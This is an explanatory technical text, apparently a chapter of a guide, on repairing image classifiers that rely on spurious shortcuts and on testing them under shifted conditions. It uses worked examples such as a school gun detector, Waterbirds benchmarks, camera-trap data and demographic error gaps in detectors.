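The gun detector's training set has 450 gun pictures from camera A and 50 from camera B, and 50 pictures without guns from camera A and 450 from camera B. If the team adds 400 gun pictures from camera B and 400 pictures without guns from camera A, all four groups have 450 pictures and the camera alone no longer predicts the label. The team could instead discard 800 pictures and keep 50 in each group, which requires no new pictures but leaves only 200 for training.

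The new pictures can introduce their own confound, even if a crew films both batches in the same new hall, because every picture from camera B in that hall would show a gun and none from camera A would. Filming guns and look-alikes with both cameras in every session is safer, even if this produces more pictures of the common combinations than the team needs.

Hard negatives help when the shortcut is a property of the object, such as "long and dark". To choose them, the team has to know what the classifier confuses with a gun. Hard negatives can also add a new shortcut. For example, umbrella photos from a shop catalogue would make a white background a sign of "no gun".

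*Stable but Wrong* (2026) measured how far such counterexamples can repair a network that has already learned a shortcut, in this case a small marker in a standard set of tiny pictures. Adding the marker to pictures of things other than cars changed the network's answer 33.5% of the time. After further training on relevant counterexamples, this fell to about 10%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. A comparison network without the shortcut changed its answer only 1.2% of the time, so the repair was incomplete.

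### Paired and generated images

Two pictures can differ only in the intended feature, for example when the same man stands in the same corridor holding a pistol in one and a phone in the other. Only that feature can then explain the difference in label. Staging such pairs takes a fixed camera and an actor who repeats the same pose. Generating them is quicker but less reliable.

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing model to turn pictures that broke a written safety policy into acceptable ones, for example by removing a weapon. For each edited picture, a second model answered about five yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had changed what it was meant to and nothing else. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and people then rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22 of every 100 edits passed both checks.

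Helbling and colleagues only edited unacceptable pictures into acceptable ones, because this gave more realistic results than the reverse. In every pair, therefore, the acceptable picture is edited and the unacceptable one is an original. They report that the pairs helped small classifiers learn from fewer examples, but a classifier could also learn to recognise traces of the editing. A team using this method should run the originals through the same editor with a harmless instruction, such as recolouring a wall.

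Fully synthetic scenes raise the same problem if only the rare group is synthetic. If the team renders all the guns for camera B and photographs everything else, a model can predict the label from the rendering style. The team should therefore render some pictures of every group. Simulated scenes also contain only what somebody thought to add, as with SMIRK's negatives.

### Masking

If the shortcut is in the background, the team can mask the background during training. This assumes that the background holds nothing the classifier legitimately needs, and it does not remove confounds on the object itself. If the classifier also needs masks after deployment, any error by the program that draws them carries over to the classifier.

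Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, avoid that last problem by using masks only in training, so the trained robot works with ordinary images. A small network marks the objects that matter for the robot's task, and the training objective penalises the robot model's attention to anything else. On a simulated coffee task, one model's success rate in scenes with irrelevant objects rose from 58% to 85%, while its rate in familiar scenes hardly changed (90% and 92%). The irrelevant objects were added to the table at random, so the test provides less evidence about confounds that overlap with the object or affect the whole image.

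Masking can also target whatever the network relies on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, find regions whose removal pushes the network towards a wrong class, fill them with neutral content, and train on the result with the original label. A network that recognises swans only by the head then has to learn the neck and wings too. They warn that masking can destroy the meaning of a picture, and filter the masks to prevent this. For example, if the mask covers a whole pistol and the label remains "gun", the network learns to recognise guns from the hand and the corridor.

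### Reweighting the groups

If new pictures are unavailable, the team can give the existing ones different weights. Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water, is the usual test. Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the birds of each kind on the matching background, so a rule that looks only at the background is right for 95% of the training pictures. With *n* pictures in total and *n*_g in group *g*, these weights make the four groups count equally:

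$$w_g = \frac{n}{4\,n_g}$$

| Group | Training pictures | Weight per picture | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.343 | 1,199 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.51 | 1,199 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 1,199 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 1,199 |

(Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the same four sizes but attach them to the wrong groups. The 95% split settles which is which.)

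Training then minimises the weighted average loss. The background rule is right for only half of the total weight, so it no longer looks attractive. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues drew each group equally often, which has the same effect on average. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 63.7% to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1%. (The 60.0% quoted earlier for ordinary training came from a run with standard settings.)

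Reweighting assumes that the groups are correctly labelled and that the small ones are varied enough. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and so does any mislabelled picture among them. The network can also memorise these 56 pictures. Once it fits every picture perfectly, all the losses are close to zero and reweighting has little effect. Reweighting therefore works best if training stops early or penalises large network weights.

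### Group DRO

Equal weights are a guess about what the network needs, since a small group may be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The procedure keeps a share *q*_g for each group, with all shares adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

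1. Draw an example from some group *g* and compute its loss.
2. Multiply *q*_g by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's values to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to *q*_g.

Suppose all four shares start at 0.25, waterbirds on land have a loss of 1.5, and the other three groups each have a loss of 0.1. With η = 1 (real step sizes are far smaller), one update per group raises the share of waterbirds on land to 0.57 and lowers each of the others to 0.14.

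With standard settings, Group DRO performed poorly. The network fitted all the training groups perfectly, which left no worst group to improve, and its worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting every training example. On Waterbirds, they raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength, and worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. Ordinary training with the same penalty scored 21.3%, because when a network can't fit every example, the rare group is the first it fails to fit.

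They also added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, because models tend to do worse on new pictures from small groups than on the training pictures. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The change raised accuracy in the worst group to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings reached 91.4%.

On Waterbirds, Group DRO's advantage over simple reweighting, 3.4 points, is only about two standard errors. The advantage was much clearer on a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where accuracy in the worst group was 77.7% with Group DRO, 64.8% with reweighting and 66.4% with ordinary training. But Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds to 93.5%, which means 65 errors instead of 30 in 1,000 pictures with the training set's mix of groups. The extra errors are acceptable only if the rare groups will be more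 common in use than in training, or if mistakes on them are more serious.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO needs to know the value of the confound for each picture. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only to know which *environment* each picture came from, such as a site or hospital. It looks for a classifier that is the best possible one in every environment at once. In the practical version, *R*_e is the average loss in environment *e*, *f* is the network's score and *w* is a multiplier on that score:

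$$\min_f \; \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The second term, the penalty, is zero if making the scores larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment. Suppose a confound is right 95% of the time at one site and 80% at another. A classifier that uses only this confound should give it a score of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 at the first site and 1.4 at the second. No single score is right for both sites, so the penalty can't reach zero. An intended feature that is right 98% of the time at both sites should get a score of 3.9 at both, so it incurs no penalty.

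The method depends on the confound's reliability differing between environments. If every site photographed its tanks in sunshine, the sun rule is equally good everywhere and the penalty doesn't discourage it. The penalty also fails when a network memorises all its training pictures, because the loss at every site is then almost zero and the penalty is close to zero whatever rule the network uses.

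### Retraining only the last layer

A network can be thought of as a feature extractor followed by a last layer that weights the features and adds them up. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the extractor often learns the intended feature even when the network's answers depend on the shortcut. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its matching background. It scored 38.4% in the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

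Their repair, deep feature reweighting, is therefore simple:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest, which turns each picture *x* into a list of features φ(*x*).
3. Take a small held-out set with equally many pictures from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to that set by logistic regression.

With labels of +1 and −1, the objective in step 4 is

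$$\min_{v,b} \; \sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i (v\cdot\varphi(x_i)+b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert v\rVert_1$$

where the last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The researchers repeated this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and the method needs minutes of computing instead of a new training run.

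Retraining the last layer fails if the feature extractor never learned the intended feature. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Alavi instead trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts. Retraining the last layer on edited pictures, in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the label, gave only 19.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

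### Working without group labels for training

Some methods guess the groups from the network's mistakes. Just Train Twice trains a first network, collects the set *E* of training pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network with a weight of *k* on those pictures:

$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\, k\sum_{i\in E} \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) + \sum_{i\notin E} \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) \Big]$$

Suppose the first network learned the sun rule from the tank collection with 5% exceptions. Then *E* contains the 50 exceptions, and *k* = 19 gives them the same total weight as the other 950 pictures. But if the first network trained long enough to memorise the exceptions, *E* is empty. If some pictures are mislabelled, *E* contains those too, and the second network learns the wrong labels more thoroughly.

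Another option, used by Teney and colleagues, is to train several networks to differ from one another. The objective is the sum of the networks' losses plus λ times a measure of their similarity. Training needs no group labels, but somebody has to choose among the networks afterwards, using a few pictures that break the confound. If one network uses the sun and another the tank, ten photographs of tanks under cloud will usually be enough to show which one uses the tank.

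The next table compares the methods on Waterbirds. The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the rest come from a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. Neither source gives a score for IRM.

| Method | Group labels for training | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Reweighting | all training pictures | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | all training pictures | 91.4% | 93.5% |
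| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | none | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | all training pictures | 89.1% | not given |
| Retraining the last layer | a small held-out set | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The two papers' results for ordinary training differ by 11 points, which is more than the difference between any two of the repairs. Small gaps between methods from different papers therefore mean little. The most surprising result is that discarding 95% of the training data, which left a balanced subset of 224 pictures (56 per group), improved accuracy in the worst group by about 14 points. So few pictures were probably enough because the network was pretrained.

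All the repairs in the table, including Just Train Twice, were tuned using group labels in a separate validation set. That set was unusually helpful because Sagawa and colleagues put half the birds of each kind on each background. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what most teams have.

### Does careful ordinary training do as well?

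*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, questioned whether specialised methods help at all. They built DomainBed, a shared benchmark of nine algorithms on seven datasets, which tests each method on a kind of data absent from training. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since a builder has no test data from the new conditions to guide the choice.

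The two sets of results are compatible because the benchmarks test different kinds of shift. In Waterbirds, the test set contains the same four groups as the training data in different proportions. Group DRO is designed for that shift, but it gives no guarantee for a group outside those four. DomainBed tests new conditions, where knowing the old groups may be of little use. A team that knows its confound can expect the gains seen on Waterbirds, but has no reason to expect the repaired classifier to do better at a site that differs in some other way.

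Even among tests of known shortcuts, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. This seems sensible, but there may be no benchmark very similar to gun detection.

### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

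Real data usually contain several shortcuts. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that correcting for one shortcut made networks rely more on another, which they called a Whac-a-Mole dilemma. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, contains images of cars with two possible shortcuts, the background and a second object.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi explains how this can happen even if the network doesn't come to rely more on the second shortcut. In the simple model used earlier, each feature adds or subtracts ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often it is right. Suppose the intended feature is right 90% of the time, so it adds or subtracts 2.2, and the background and a watermark are each right 95% of the time (2.9). The table shows the scores of pictures in which the intended feature is right. A positive score gives the right answer.

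| Misleading shortcuts | Before | After removing the background shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |
| Background only | 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 + 2.9 = 5.1 |
| Both | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.7 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |

The repair makes the model fail on the first group because the background had been cancelling out the watermark. The lowest score still improves, from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that, for this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group, counting every combination of misleading shortcuts, although individual groups can get worse. A team doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the intended feature outweighs those that remain.

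The same pattern appeared in photographs. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% once Alavi removed both shortcuts. In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points in the groups where only the other four were misleading. Teams would miss such a loss if they checked only the shortcut they removed, so they should compare accuracy in every group before and after the removal.

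### When the edited pictures are wrong

Alavi removes shortcuts by training on edited pictures, for example with a new background. The full procedure, called PEEL (propose, edit, evaluate, learn), needs no group labels. It tests candidate edits and keeps those that change the network's scores more than edits known to be irrelevant do. After a small sample is checked for damage to the object, PEEL retrains the network on the edited pictures.

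The check matters because some edits alter the object while the old label stays in place. If the intended feature is right with probability *p*, and σ is the probability of the label that all the remaining shortcuts together imply, the simple model tolerates a share of such bad edits below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma}{2p-1}$$

With *p* = 0.98 and one remaining shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 8.3%. With no shortcut left, σ is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. In the watermark experiment, with only the background repaired, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad. This was worse than the formula predicted, and Alavi attributes the difference to the small share of waterbirds. People rejected 23% of the *SafetyPairs* edits that had passed the automatic check. Not all of the rejected edits would have had wrong labels, but if a little over a third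 did, the share of bad edits would exceed 8.3%.

PEEL's best results depend on exact edits. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for a version that identifies the shortcuts from the network's mistakes.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Celebrity hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | none available |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
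| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

The exact edits came from a library built for these benchmarks, and the program only had to select the right tool. That library contains as much knowledge of the shortcuts as group labels do, so the first PEEL row shows what perfect edits can achieve, not what a team without group labels can expect. With generated edits, which are the realistic case, retraining the last layer was better on all three datasets. The generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background. Better image editors could narrow this gap.

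### Eight exceptions per group

Most of these benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, April 2026) compared five repairs on datasets with far fewer. Most of its datasets had 800 training pictures, including 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation pictures, including 2 in each.

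Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network. Two find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the confound. One removes that direction, and the other penalises the network for responding to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, makes small realistic changes to a picture until the network changes its answer. If an expert confirms that the object is unchanged, the method adds the changed picture to the training data with its original label. The table shows accuracy in the worst group for three of these artificially skewed datasets and for one smaller medical dataset that was not altered.

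| Task and confound | Before | Last layer | Group DRO | Penalty on the confound | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Training on the changed pictures gave the highest average accuracy across the four groups on six of nine datasets. But the "expert" judging them was a network trained on balanced data for the same task, which a builder with a biased dataset doesn't have. A human in its place would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures per dataset. On a second version of the tissue data, with a different imbalance, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

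The comparison also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally replaces ordinary training, but Delzer and Bender applied it to an already biased network so that every method had the same starting point. They retrained the last layer on 32 pictures that the network had already seen and usually classified perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. Last-layer retraining did well with 93 pictures per group, as in the follicle data. The study is therefore good evidence that all the methods become unreliable when exceptions are this scarce, but weak evidence about which method is best.

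Choosing the settings was a large part of the problem. With two validation pictures in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network that is right half the time will get both right in a quarter of cases. Some methods did better with inaccurate group labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender take this as a sign that the choice of settings was close to random.

They also tried to infer the groups with SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps into clusters. It gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets, almost always after a person had drawn the clusters by hand, and it was consistently accurate only for the simplest, artificial pictures. In one case they wanted to group tissue images by hospital, but SpRAy grouped them by another real confound, a black bar across some of the images.

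### Choosing a method

If the team knows the confound and has recorded it for every picture, it should first add new pictures to the small groups. A hundred new exceptions probably help more than a better algorithm, and some of them must go into the validation set. The team can then take a pretrained network and retrain its last layer on a balanced set of held-out pictures. If accuracy on the worst group is still too low, the team can next try reweighting and Group DRO with strong regularisation. If a group is completely empty, as with the first thousand tank photographs, neither method can help until the group has examples.

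Often the team knows the confound but has recorded it for only some of the pictures. Labelling 100 held-out pictures in each group is then usually enough for last-layer retraining, and takes much less work than labelling the whole collection. Approximate labels can also work. Sagawa and colleagues ran Group DRO on the celebrity photographs with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy in the worst original group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% with ordinary training. If the team has recorded only the site, it can treat sites as environments or as groups, as long as each site has pictures with both labels.

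If nobody knows the confound, the training data alone can't identify it. As Alavi notes, two causal accounts can fit the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable. Just Train Twice is easy to try, but its results depend heavily on its settings. On the celebrity photographs it scored 81.1% in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues and 49.8% in Alavi's. A better use of the effort is to train two networks that have to differ and run both on unlabelled footage from the places where the detector will work. If one learned to detect sunshine and the other learned to detect tanks, they will give different answers for tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine. A person can look through those pictures to see what the networks are responding to differently, and labelling the pictures provides examples of the groups missing from the training data.

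## Testing under conditions the training data did not contain

A repaired classifier can do well on every group in the team's own data and still fail at a new site, because all those groups came from the same collection. Testing on pictures taken under different conditions can reveal this, and is most useful if the team controls what differs. If the site, camera and season all change at once, the team can't tell from a drop in accuracy what to fix.

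### Building a shifted test

The team should set aside whole sites, sensors and periods before training starts. For the school's gun detector, the plan might look like this:

| Test set | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Eight schools left out of training | buildings, light, people | camera types, months, props |
| Training schools, new camera | sensor, compression | corridors, actors, props |
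| Training schools, six months later | season, clothing, furniture | cameras, props |
| Crossed cases | which camera goes with guns | cameras, corridors, props |

Each set needs pictures with and without guns, labelled by the same rule as the training data. If the rule differs, a lower score may only reflect the different definition, as may have happened with the pneumonia labels from Mount Sinai. The team also needs a separate shifted set for choosing settings, because a test used to choose a model overstates how well that model performs.

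Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a careful test of this kind with camera traps, which take photographs when they detect heat or movement. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They reserved nine randomly chosen locations for the final test and one for validation. At the other ten, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. They alternated days because splitting the images at a single date would also have introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and animals. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

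| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the gap, from 22 points to 11, but errors still more than doubled at new locations. The crops kept each location's light and camera angle, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Differences in species probably don't explain it, since the overall mix was similar at both sets of locations. The scores for familiar locations may also be slightly too high, because the same animal could walk past on both an odd day and an even one.

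These scores are outdated because they come from an older network design, but researchers still use the images. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the African savanna. Moving a classifier from one continent to the other is a harder test, but the vegetation, species and cameras all change together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the background.

### Crossed cases

Testing at new sites may not expose a shortcut. If camera A also films most of the guns at the new schools, a detector that recognises camera A will still pass. In a *crossed case*, such as a gun filmed by camera B, the confound points to the wrong answer. In a *matched case*, it points to the right one.

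With only two classes, every wrong answer to a crossed case is also the answer that the confound suggests, so crossed errors alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a classifier that is simply poor. Comparing them with matched cases can. As a rough model, suppose the detector follows the confound in a share *s* of cases, uses the intended rule in a share *t*, and guesses in the remaining share *g*. Then

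$$\text{matched accuracy} = s + t + \tfrac{g}{2}, \qquad \text{crossed accuracy} = t + \tfrac{g}{2}$$

and the difference between them is *s*. A detector that scores 98% on matched cases and 60% on crossed ones follows the confound 38% of the time. One that scores 60% on both doesn't follow it at all, but guesses 80% of the time.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports such a comparison for CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The differences of 18 and 9 points suggest moderate reliance on the background. A team can also build a crossed test from unedited photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. It trains on photographs in which each animal appears against only one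 background, then tests mainly on photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

Tasks with more than two possible outcomes give clearer evidence. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot models that receive a written instruction and camera images. In simulation, each of two tasks always had its own camera viewpoint during training, and the crossed test swapped the viewpoints. A robot could then follow the instruction, attempt the task paired with that viewpoint in training, or do neither. The table gives averages over three training runs.

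| Robot model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Attempted the other task, crossed pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% | shortcut |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | general weakness on new pairs |
| SmolVLA, repaired | 74% | 73% | 0% | intended rule |

π₀ competently carried out the wrong task, while the unrepaired SmolVLA failed without attempting that task. Without the fourth column, the two would look almost equally bad and seem to have failed for the same reason. The viewpoint may still have interfered with SmolVLA's movements, because success on crossed pairs rose by 63 points after a repair that only made it harder to identify the task from the image. A shortcut rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the confound has no effect.

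The repair adds a small network that predicts the task from the image features, and trains the rest of the model to make that prediction difficult. Gerigk and colleagues chose the repair's strength partly by looking at success on the crossed pairs, so the improved scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A repaired version of another model, π₀.₅, attempted the wrong task in 28% of crossed trials on average, but that average combines two successful runs with one that still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time.

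The researchers repeated the test with a real robot that placed a cup on the left or right. When only the cup's colour was correlated with the side in training, a variant of SmolVLA succeeded in 57.5% of crossed trials and followed the colour in 17.5%. When a blue towel in the background was also correlated with the side, it followed the cues in every crossed trial, although it succeeded in every familiar one. A team should therefore test confounds together as well as one at a time.

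### ObjectNet, WILDS and later tests

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 pictures meant to break these habits. They asked people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions on how to turn the object, where to stand and which room to use. The pictures cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared kinds, image networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of the drop occurred because ObjectNet's pictures often show other things too. Ali Borji found in 2020 that networks did considerably better when given only the part of the picture with the object.

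WILDS (2021) collects distribution shifts that arise in practice. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes it as ten real-world datasets on which large gaps persist, even for methods that do well on artificial tasks. In one dataset, the task is to identify the species in camera-trap pictures, and the test pictures come from new cameras. In the original results, models trained in the ordinary way scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones, on a measure that gives every species equal weight. In another dataset, the task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Accuracy was 93.2% at familiar hospitals and 70.3% at a new one.

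A third dataset contains satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that later images pose a different challenge from a reversed confound. If a type of building stands mainly in one region in both periods, recognising the region still helps a model identify the building in the later images. Passing such a test is therefore evidence that the model can handle new dates, but gives little evidence about whether it relies on shortcuts.

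Recent results on older benchmarks show slow progress. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tests whether a method trained on three of these styles can classify images in the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 87.3% for the best method and 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation. Ordinary training scored 95.9% on photographs but only 77.1% on sketches.

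### When ordinary and shifted scores rise together

A team often has to choose among models before it has a good shifted test. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined whether the ordinary score is a usable guide. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test against its accuracy on the ordinary one. On many shifts the points lay close to a straight line:

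$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + b$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope *a* and the offset *b* depend on the shift. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.7, a model that scores 84% on the ordinary test should score 62% on the shifted one. A model that scores 95% on the ordinary test should score 83% on the shifted one, and a model that scores 99% should score 95%.

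The fit was very close for some shifts. On a scale where 1 means a perfect line, it was 0.996 for 219 models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet and 0.984 for the satellite images. It was looser for wildlife at new cameras, at 0.88 among pretrained models and 0.54 among models trained from scratch. Changing the settings, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. For shifts like these, the model with the best ordinary score is usually the best choice for new conditions, though its score there will be lower.

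The tissue images from WILDS did not follow the pattern. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a hospital left out of training. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images, reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

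The line seems odd if shortcuts are common, because a model that exploits a confound should gain on the ordinary test and lose on the shifted one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the line to the benchmarks, many of which don't change the harmful correlations. Suppose the intended rule is right 90% of the time everywhere, while the confound is right 95% of the time in the training data and 92% at a new site. A model that follows the confound is then more accurate on both tests than one that follows the intended rule. It is less accurate on the shifted test only if the confound's reliability there falls below 90%.

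Averaging can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted tests for subsets of similar examples where the trend breaks down, and found them across widely used benchmarks. According to MIT LIDS's *Why It's Critical to Move Beyond Overly Aggregated Machine Learning Metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average there was high. A search through many subsets can find a bad one by chance, so a team should confirm any such subset with models not used in the search.

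Wrong labels can also break the trend between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy under new conditions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), satellite-image models followed the trend when the labels were clean. When some labels were wrong and a confound was present, models that fitted every training example no longer followed it, but stopping training early restored it. Cleaning labels may therefore improve a classifier at new sites by more than the ordinary test suggests.

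Some methods estimate accuracy on the shifted test from a model's confidence or from disagreement between models, so that nobody has to label the test. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that these methods fail on datasets whose groups involve a strong spurious correlation. This makes sense because a network that follows the sun rule can be very confident about a sunny wood, so people still have to label crossed cases.

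### Differences in recognising people

Systems that detect people need to be tested on different groups of people. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on street pictures labelled for age, sex and skin tone. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The first version of the study also reported that they missed people with darker skin about 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin, and that this gap widened in dim, low-contrast pictures. The revised version keeps the age gap as its main result but gives skin tone less prominence, so the skin-tone figure is less secure than the age figure.

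A detector may miss children more often because they are shorter and so cover fewer pixels at the same distance, or because street data probably contain fewer of them. To separate these causes, the team can compare children and adults of equal height in pixels. If the detector misses 15% of both groups at 60 to 80 pixels, size explains the gap there and a sharper camera may help. If it still misses children twice as often, the team should collect more pictures of children. The team can compare skin tones in the same way, within the same lighting, distance and degree of concealment. In 2019, Wilson and colleagues found a gap by skin tone that neither time of day nor partial concealment explained, so poor light is unlikely to be the whole cause. Whatever the cause, the team has to report the gap at the sizes and light levels that occur on the road, because the car is more likely to hit a person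 it misses.

Face recognition is a different task, in which the program decides whether two pictures show the same person. A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms for demographic differences, using about 18 million images. False matches, in which the program takes two people for one, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. If a threshold allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons for one group, a group with a rate 50 times as high will have one in 2,000. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The rate of failures to match two pictures of the same person varied much less, usually by a factor below 3.

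The two kinds of error seem to have different causes. The large differences in false matches appeared even with good application photographs, so poor images can't be the main reason. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter, although NIST did not train any algorithms to test this. Missed matches were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean when one photograph was a lower-quality picture from a border crossing, and poor exposure is a plausible cause. More training data may therefore reduce false matches, but better lighting and cameras are more promising for reducing missed matches.

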